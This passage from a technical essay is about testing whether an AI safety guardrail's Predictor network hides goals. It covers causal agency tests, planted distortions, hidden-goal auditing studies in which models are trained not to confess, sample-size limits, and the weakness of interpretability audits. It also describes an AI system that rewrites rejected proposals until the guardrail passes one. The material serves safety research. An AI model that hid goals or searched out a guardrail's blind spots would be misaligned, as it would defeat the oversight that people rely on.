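Suppose two training runs for the town give 0.48 and 0.70. Their penalties are 0.029 and 0.023, which average 0.026. The average of the two answers, 0.59, has a penalty of only 0.0002, so averaging the answers removes nearly all the error. If both runs give 0.48, averaging removes none of it. A developer can estimate the gain from averaging without the exact posterior, but not the error that all the runs share, so networks that all give 0.48 would look as good as networks that all give the exact posterior of 0.60.

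Approximation error tends to recur in every run because every run uses the same design. Estimation error varies with the data, and optimization error varies with the seed. But a flaw in the training method, such as the GFlowNet fault that drives the probability of stopping towards zero, can also recur across runs.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found an error that several networks shared without a goal causing it. They trained three networks on resamples of one set of simulated stroke patients. All three learned an interaction in which two laboratory values partly cancelled each other's effect on the risk of death, with strengths of -0.55, -0.57 and -0.85, although the simulation contained no such interaction. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show whether a pattern is real or an artefact of training, or whether a goal produced it.

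A goal could also appear in only one training run or recur across several. If Bengio and colleagues are right that dangerous networks are rare and that training doesn't favour them, a goal that arose by accident should almost never recur in a second run. Goals that training rewards should recur often. If one run out of eight gives 0.48 and the other seven give 0.60, the low answer could be due to bad luck or an accidental goal. Averaging would help in both cases, because the mean is 0.585 and the guardrail would still block the chemical. When Hülskamp and colleagues averaged eight full-size networks, the result beat the average member on all 38 classification datasets and all 13 regression datasets in one collection.

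The disagreement in their experiments fell mostly on a small share of inputs, probably those that are rare under the prior. These inputs are likely to include questions about dangerous actions, where distortion by a goal would matter most, so a tester should expect honest networks to disagree most on those questions.

Retraining can also help show whether errors follow harm because of a goal or because data on harms are scarce, a question the outcome regression left open. Developers could train new networks on data in which harmless outcomes are as scarce as harmful ones. If scarcity caused the error, the answer about herons should also fall to about 0.48. If it stays at 0.60 while the answer about illness remains at 0.48, scarcity alone isn't the cause.

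### A causal definition of an agent

The most direct test for a goal is to change what the system's outputs bring about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock blocking a pipe isn't one, since it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

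In one of their examples, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that has learned about the change will try to go left.

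Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. They draw a causal graph with two nodes for each variable, one for its value and one for its mechanism:

1. The experimenter holds everything fixed except two nodes, changes one of them, and draws an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, the experimenter cuts the first variable off from everything it affects. If the response survives, the variable matters for its own sake. The mouse still responds to the cheese's location, but it would ignore the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.
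3. The experimenter then cuts the responding variable off from everything it affects. If the response disappears, it existed for the sake of its consequences.

An arrow that passes both cutting tests runs from something the agent values to a decision it makes. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right structure, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available option and know about each change before they choose.

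### Changing what the answer does

In the town example, the decision would be the network's answer, and the mechanism to change would be the guardrail's rule. Developers could train networks under the usual rule, under a reversed rule that approves the chemical when the answer is 0.5 or more, and under a rule that ignores the answer and decides by coin toss. The correct answer is 0.60 under all three rules, because the question is always what happens if the town adds the chemical.

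| Cause of error | Approve below 0.5 | Approve at 0.5 or more | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sampler neglects graph 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Constant tilt against illness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Training rewards approval | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Training rewards keeping the chemical out | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Because runs differ, each rule needs several networks. If answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, then with three networks per rule, a difference of 0.49 between two rules' average answers would be about two standard errors.

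A constant bias passes this test. It is a preference by LawZero's definition, but Kenton and colleagues wouldn't count it as a sign of agency, because it doesn't change with the effects of the answer.

If the answers do follow the rule, the cutting tests can help identify the goal. Suppose the waterworks secretly used plain water after every approval. Answering 0.48 under the usual rule would still serve the goal of a network trained to get approvals. But approval would no longer serve the goal of a network trained to make people ill, so its answer should return to 0.60.

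The main difficulty is that a trained network has fixed weights. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They likewise count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A fixed network can still respond to a rule described in its prompt. The two-by-two test of stated use checks for that response, while retraining tests the process that made the network.

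The Scientist AI's training should not depend on the guardrail's rule, because Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training. Changing the rule would then leave every row of the table flat. A flat result would confirm that this part of the design works. But it would be little evidence about whether a goal had entered one network by accident, because such an accident would not depend on the rule either.

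A result that isn't flat would reveal a leak. Developers could create a leak without noticing, for example by training several Predictors and keeping the one whose guardrail the operators liked best. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out selecting future Predictors by their effects in deployment.

The data can carry information about effects too. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that earlier researchers had judged safe because it maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not real clicks. If developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how recommendations influence people also changes the model, and so the recommendations. The town's archive might also contain old forecasts and records of what people did after reading them. An honest Predictor should learn from these records, so developers have to keep the dataset fixed when they change the rule,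 or they can't tell a leak from a justified change in the posterior.

### Planting a known distortion

None of these tests means much until someone has shown that it can detect a real distortion. Based on the tilt formula, an easy way to plant one is to add a constant to the log-odds of selected answers.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did almost exactly this. They used data from a real trial to train eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made three flawed copies of each. Some copies had 1.0 subtracted from the log-odds for a particular group of patients. Others had the effect of a risk factor reversed, or an abrupt step in risk added at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times. It could see only the models' predictions and wasn't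 told which models were flawed.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversal. A short script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect these kinds of flaws found all 24.

The auditor was much less reliable at recognizing the absence of a problem. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model. An auditor like this is better at suggesting where to look than at establishing that a network has no problems.

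The planted flaws were also easier to find than the distortions that matter here. The groups contained 6% to 13% of patients, whereas a goal might affect ten queries in a million. The shift was twice the size of the town's -0.49, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for.

Access to the weights made little difference to whether an AI auditor found an error in a network's predictions. In their simulated study, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. The network's predicted log-odds of death for this group were 1.6 too low. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three with only predictions. With the weights but without the tool, it found the group in at most two of three runs, whatever its instructions. The audit located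 the error, which came from bad record-keeping, but the same report would also have been consistent with a goal of hiding those deaths.

### Hidden goals in language models

Planted goals in language models resemble the worry about the Scientist AI more closely, because the behaviour comes from training and the model may conceal it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the hidden goal of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training, and challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that worked, which was to inspect the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders. These break a network's activity into more interpretable pieces.

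Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a helper model that wrote varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or alter internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had the right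 evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, so a more capable investigator might gain more from such tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports no clear gain for auditing agents from activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity.

Information about the training data can reveal more than a model's internals. Some models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and none of the tools for examining their internals helped the investigator find this behaviour. But when the investigator made the models write the user's messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in their training data. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

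How easily auditors find a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues used several methods to train the same harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, into small models, and matched how strongly the models showed each habit. Activation oracles led to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3% in models that had learned the habit from another model's outputs. When the researchers worked the habit into the model's original training data, a more realistic method, the rate was about 11%. A goal that arose during ordinary training may therefore be harder to find than most planted ones.

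Planting a behaviour in a model can also make detection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a behaviour into a model often damages its general abilities, and that one common tool for reading a model's internals worked better on the less damaged models. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

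To plant a goal in the Predictor, developers would have to break the rules that are supposed to prevent goals, for example by rewarding approvals. The experiment therefore measures what the tests would catch if those rules failed. Even if the tests caught every planted goal, that wouldn't show how likely training is to produce a goal.

Planting faults that serve no goal as well would be more useful. For each of 24 networks, developers could toss a coin to decide whether to train it to distort its answers to win approval or to make its sampler neglect graph 1. Both kinds would return 0.48 for the town. Testers who didn't know the results of the tosses would say which networks had a goal. Testers who guessed would get 17 or more right only about 3% of the time.

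## How far the tests can support a claim of no goals

Suppose a tester runs all these tests on the town's network and finds no sign of a goal. The network may have no goal, or the tester may have asked too few questions or the wrong ones. Even with unlimited questions, the same answers can fit several combinations of goals and reasoning flaws.

### How many questions a test needs

Take the simplest case, in which the tester knows the exact answers and has averaged out the rewording noise. Suppose the remaining errors vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, close to the spread that Potash found in the less consistent models. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 0.05, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no lean. The number of items needed is:

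n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.3/0.05)² ≈ 280

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Near 50%, a lean of 0.05 is a little over one percentage point. The table gives the numbers for some other tests with the same error rates.

| Test | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Lean of 0.05 in one set of items | 280 |
| Difference of 0.05 between separate sets of harmful and harmless items | 565 in each set |
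| Difference of 0.05 within matched pairs whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 | 113 pairs |
| Lean of 0.05 when testing 1,000 candidate goals | 865 |
| Goal that shifts 1% of answers by -0.49 | 30,000 |

Separate sets need more items because both averages contain errors, whereas in matched pairs many of the errors cancel.

A tester who checked 1,000 candidate goals at the usual 5% level would get about 50 false alarms from an honest network. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by 1,000, which replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 4.06. This only triples the number of items needed, and even a million candidate goals would require only about 1,400. Writing items that bear on each goal is harder. A tester can't detect a preference for one supplier's chemicals from questions about illness unless some of them name the supplier.

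Rewording noise raises these numbers. If the noise is 0.5, about the level in three of Potash's seven models, detecting a lean of 0.05 takes about 1,070 items, each asked in one wording. Asking each item in three wordings reduces this to 545 items but takes 1,635 questions, so writing new items is better than rewording old ones when new items are easy to write.

Failing to detect a lean doesn't establish that the lean is small. If 280 items give an average error of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.015 to 0.055. The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't detected a lean, but a lean of 0.05 is still plausible. To claim that the lean is below 0.05, the tester needs the whole interval to lie between -0.05 and 0.05. If the true lean is zero, about 380 items give an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

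### Distortions under rare conditions

An average is a poor way to find a distortion that affects only a few questions, so the tester can instead check each answer and count the distorted ones. If the network distorts its answers to a fraction r of all queries, the chance that n random queries include none of these is (1 - r)ⁿ, or about exp(-rn) when r is small. This chance falls to about 5% when rn is 3. A tester who finds no distorted answers in n random queries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 queries, the limit is 3 in 1,000. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 queries.

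This calculation assumes that the tester can recognise a distortion from a single answer. With a spread of 0.3, an honest network would give an answer at least 0.49 too low about one time in 20, so one such answer is weak evidence of distortion. If the tester recognises only half of the distorted answers, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The limit also applies only to queries drawn the same way as the test queries. If no kind of query is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the limit for real use is 3k/n. Replaying a random sample of the guardrail's real queries keeps k close to 1, as long as the queries don't change.

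But another AI system chooses which actions to propose to the guardrail, so k may have no useful limit. Suppose the network distorts ten queries in a million, all about one chemical. If the other system proposes that chemical every day, the network distorts every answer that matters. Even without information about the flaw, the other system will tend to find the queries on which the guardrail is wrong if it keeps rewriting rejected proposals until one passes. With 100,000 random variants, it has a 63% chance of reaching at least one of the distorted queries.

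Testers can run the same kind of search themselves before deployment. Any distortion they find is evidence, but if they find none, they can't apply the 3/n rule, because their queries weren't a random sample. They have learned only that one search method found none, and a more capable system might search better.

### One pattern of errors, several explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a problem that larger samples can't solve. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could work out what a person wants from their behaviour. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do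 in every situation.

The observer still can't identify the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this.

Such a planner looks contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then describe three absurd explanations that are almost as short as any can be:

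- The person wants nothing and follows the observed behaviour as a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always chooses the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more instructions. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because it must be able to generate that behaviour.

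Reversing both parts of a correct explanation causes a similar problem. The behaviour of someone who wants health and usually chooses well also fits someone who wants illness and usually chooses badly. The second explanation is only slightly longer, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing than the rest of their argument, because an accurate account of a mind could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate its behaviour. Even then, the reversed explanation would remain a problem.

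### Goals and flaws in the town's network

The test that reverses the guardrail's rule seems to offer good evidence of a goal. Suppose the prompt states the rule, and the network returns 0.48 when answers below 0.5 lead to approval but 0.60 when answers of 0.5 or more do. At least three explanations fit:

| What the network wants | Flaw in its reasoning | Approve below 0.5 | Approve at 0.5 or more |
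|---|---|---|---|
| To get the chemical approved | None | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| To keep the chemical out | It reads every approval rule backwards | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | The words "approve below" lower its answers | 0.48 | 0.60 |

More tests can rule out these particular flaws. The tester could rewrite the first rule as "block at 0.5 or more", which has the same meaning without the words "approve below". A network that lowers its estimate to get approval would still return 0.48, while one that reacts to the words would return 0.60. The tester could also ask the network to choose directly whether to add the chemical, which leaves no rule to misread.

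However, someone could replace each failed explanation with a broader one. The network might have the goal of keeping the chemical out but reverse every choice it makes. Or it may have no goal, but a flaw lowers its answers whenever low answers would lead to approval, no matter how the prompt describes the rule. These explanations predict the same results as the first one in every possible test of this kind.

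A narrow reaction to approval rules would be as dangerous for the guardrail as a goal. The distinction matters mainly for predicting what the network will do in untested situations. For example, a network with the goal of gaining approval might also distort its answer about whether the town's records are reliable, while a narrow reaction to approval rules gives no reason to expect that.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a practical sign of intention is a system reliably producing an outcome that behaviour without a goal would almost never reach. This test can show that a pattern of errors is unlikely to be an accident, but not which goal produced it. The test also requires many answers from the system.

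### What knowledge of training can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them, but the developers of a trained network can often supply similar information from the training process.

If a goal and a flaw predict every answer equally well, then by Bayes' rule the answers don't change their relative probability. Developers who rewarded approvals during training might start out thinking a goal is ten times as likely as a flaw. Developers who trained only on a fixed set of past data might think a flaw is 1,000 times as likely as a goal. After seeing the same answers, the two groups could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

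The exact posterior also helps because it gives a tester the honest answers for small problems, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has no agreed standard for how a rational person would act. But even if the network's answers are perfect, its goal could be to give exactly those answers. The claim of no goals therefore needs a definition that excludes this case. LawZero's definition of honesty does so because it concerns only preferences about the effects of answers.

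Bengio and colleagues' argument about training can serve as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, though it was not written as one. If training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, a goal about outcomes could arise only by accident. How reassuring this is depends on how often such accidents happen, which is the part of the safety theorem that nobody has measured.

Developers can inspect some of this directly. Bengio and colleagues describe a way to build part of consequence invariance into the code. One part of the penalty uses the fixed data to train the network's beliefs about the past and how the world works. The other trains its predictions about the future to follow from those beliefs. A stop-gradient, an instruction that blocks corrections from flowing backwards through part of a calculation, prevents errors in these predictions from changing the beliefs.

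For the town, the weights on the three graphs belong to the first part and the forecast of illness belongs to the second. Even if a lower forecast would improve the second part of the penalty, the stop-gradient prevents training from lowering the weight on graph 1 for that reason. An auditor could confirm that the stop-gradient is in place by reading the code, without querying the network. The construction doesn't prevent accidental goals, and Bengio and colleagues haven't yet established whether it fully satisfies their formal definition of invariance.

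Developers would also have to show that they followed the design. Records of every training run and every discarded network could show whether someone chose the final network because operators liked its decisions. Such records are evidence about the developers' actions, so they remain useful even if the network can recognise tests.

### Is there an objective measure of goals?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that a claim about a system's goals can be objective. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

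One argument concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. The town's network might aim to get the chemical approved, to please the waterworks or to keep its answers below 0.5. All three goals fit the same answers under the usual rule.

They also argue that a goal needn't have a recognisable form inside the system. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese by learning to search for something yellow, without representing cheese.

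To illustrate the first of these problems, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but these classifiers did no better than chance.

The experiment is weak evidence about goals because sorting data points into classes isn't a goal in the sense that matters for the Scientist AI, and because it is hard to find anything in raw weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might reflect limits of their classifiers, although both simple and more flexible ones failed.

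Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about specificity is stronger, but it doesn't prevent useful measurement. Two testers who use the same queries and exact answers may disagree about the network's ultimate goal and still agree that its errors make approval more likely. If two descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour, the testers can look for the difference. For example, they could tell the network that the waterworks now opposes the chemical, so that the goal of pleasing the waterworks no longer predicts the same errors as the goal of getting approval. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

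MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that reduces the need to guess a system's final goal. If a system's choices give no further information about a distant outcome once we know some nearer variables, then its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the nearer variables as for the distant outcome. They write that an agent with a goal for next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow".

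For the Predictor, the nearer variables might be each proposal and the guardrail's decision about it. A hidden preference for one supplier could then appear in the pattern of approvals even if the tester had never thought of suppliers. This assumes that the record of proposals contains everything that connects the answers to the final outcome. Another limit is that the theorem applies to the original score, not to the version that measures only departures from the posterior.

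Searching for any pattern at all brings back the problem that every list of answers fits some set of preferences. The tester can guard against this by searching for patterns in half of the proposals and testing the best-fitting one on the other half. Because the tester chooses that pattern before seeing the second half, the test needs no correction for the number of patterns tried.

A system's score may also differ between sets of queries. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that changing the environment might distinguish a true goal from one that happens to fit the original environment. That would strengthen the case for a particular goal, but it wouldn't rule out untested goals.

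### Searching for dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the assumption that dangerous networks are rare, instead of testing a single network:

1. Start many networks from independent random weights and record their training penalties.
2. Train many networks independently and record the penalties they reach.
3. Choose narrow loss bands, especially those where trained networks are common.
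4. Search those bands for networks that would cause the specified harm despite the guardrail.

R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band before training. If the search finds that many networks in a band are dangerous, R_shell can't be as small as the safety argument requires. Bengio and colleagues accept that such searches "can refute small-R_shell claims but cannot certify them on their own". Showing that R_shell is small would require a structural argument or a reliable way to sample the networks in each band.

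Simple sampling can't practically show that dangerous networks are very rare. By the 3/n rule, if none of 30 independently trained networks is dangerous, we can be 95% confident that the training process produces dangerous networks less than about 10% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion networks, none of them dangerous.

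Even testing those networks wouldn't measure R_shell, because it describes networks before training, and random weights almost never predict as well as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states of a system have a given energy, with the training penalty in place of energy. They also mention Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics, which adds random noise at each training step so that the network keeps moving among different weight settings. These methods might explore a band more thoroughly, but they could still miss a small dangerous region.

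A search that deliberately pushes networks towards harm can show that a dangerous network with a low penalty exists, but its success rate doesn't measure how common such networks are. A thousand of them could be a large share of a band or a negligible one, so a tester needs to estimate their frequency to refute a claim that they are rare.

Judging whether a network is dangerous is also difficult because the definition uses the exact posterior's probability of harm over a whole deployment, which nobody can calculate for a realistic system. Tests would have to use small simulated worlds or a simpler sign of danger, such as the network wrongly approving several linked actions.

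Researchers could also test whether training makes dangerous networks more common. Within a loss band, they would check whether features such as the size of the corrections or the steepness of the penalty predict which networks are dangerous. Suppose one network in 1,000 is dangerous overall, but one in ten is dangerous among those in a flat part of the penalty. Training that strongly favoured flat regions could then raise the dangerous fraction up to 100-fold. If no measured feature predicted danger, that would support the claim that training doesn't favour dangerous networks. Researchers would need enough examples of dangerous networks to run this test.

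### Looking inside the network

Inspecting a network's internal activity could provide evidence that its answers can't. Suppose researchers found a feature that was active only when the honest answer was just above the guardrail's threshold. If switching it off changed the answer for the town from 0.48 to 0.60, they would have good evidence that the feature caused the distortion. They could then use many other questions to test what activates it.

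Finding no such feature is much less informative. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit finds half of such goals. A clean audit lowers the chance only to about 0.5%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about one in 100,000 if each had an independent 50% chance of finding the goal. In practice, audits that use similar tools are likely to miss the same goals. In the experiments with planted goals, the audits' success also varied greatly with how researchers planted the goals.

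Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

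According to Lindsey, these tools are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. The problem is worse for the Predictor's quick answers, which each give a single probability with no written reasoning.

For now, tools of this kind can help researchers find a goal or investigate a suspicious answer, but they can't establish that a network has no goals. A complete account of how the network calculates its answers would come closer. Even then, researchers would have to decide which internal mechanisms count as goals.

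### Claims in order of strength

The table orders the claims a tester might make, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| No lean above 0.05 on this kind of query | Exact answers and about 380 varied items, if the spread is 0.3 |
| No lean above 0.05 for any of 1,000 listed outcomes | Items that bear on every outcome, and a correction for testing 1,000 of them |
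| Large distortions in fewer than ten queries per million | 300,000 random queries from real use, and a test that recognises a distortion in one answer |
| No large distortion on queries that another AI system chooses | An argument that covers every query the system could propose, supported by adversarial searches |
| Training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | Small, well-supported values of R_shell and C_bad, and evidence that developers followed the training design |
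| The network has no goals | A definition of a goal, and reliable evidence that nothing in the network meets it, including on queries nobody has asked |

Testers could establish the first claim for problems small enough to solve exactly. Establishing the third would take a lot of work, but it would be possible if testers could estimate the correct answers well enough. More test questions aren't enough to establish the fourth claim or any after it, because those claims cover queries or networks that the tester can't sample.

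The earlier and later claims don't imply each other. A training process might almost never produce a dangerous Predictor but often produce one with a lean of 0.05. A network with no measurable lean could still distort ten answers in a million.

A guardrail can use a limit on the size of errors even when their cause is unknown. Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a safety margin around its threshold, based on how far the Predictor's answers may be from the posterior. If tests showed that errors on the guardrail's queries rarely exceed 0.5 in log-odds, the town could block actions at a predicted probability of harm of 0.38 instead of 0.5. An answer of 0.48 would then block the chemical whether a goal or a poor sampler had lowered it. The margin would also block some actions whose true probability of harm is below 0.5, and it wouldn't protect against a network that distorted its answers more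 on queries the tests didn't cover.
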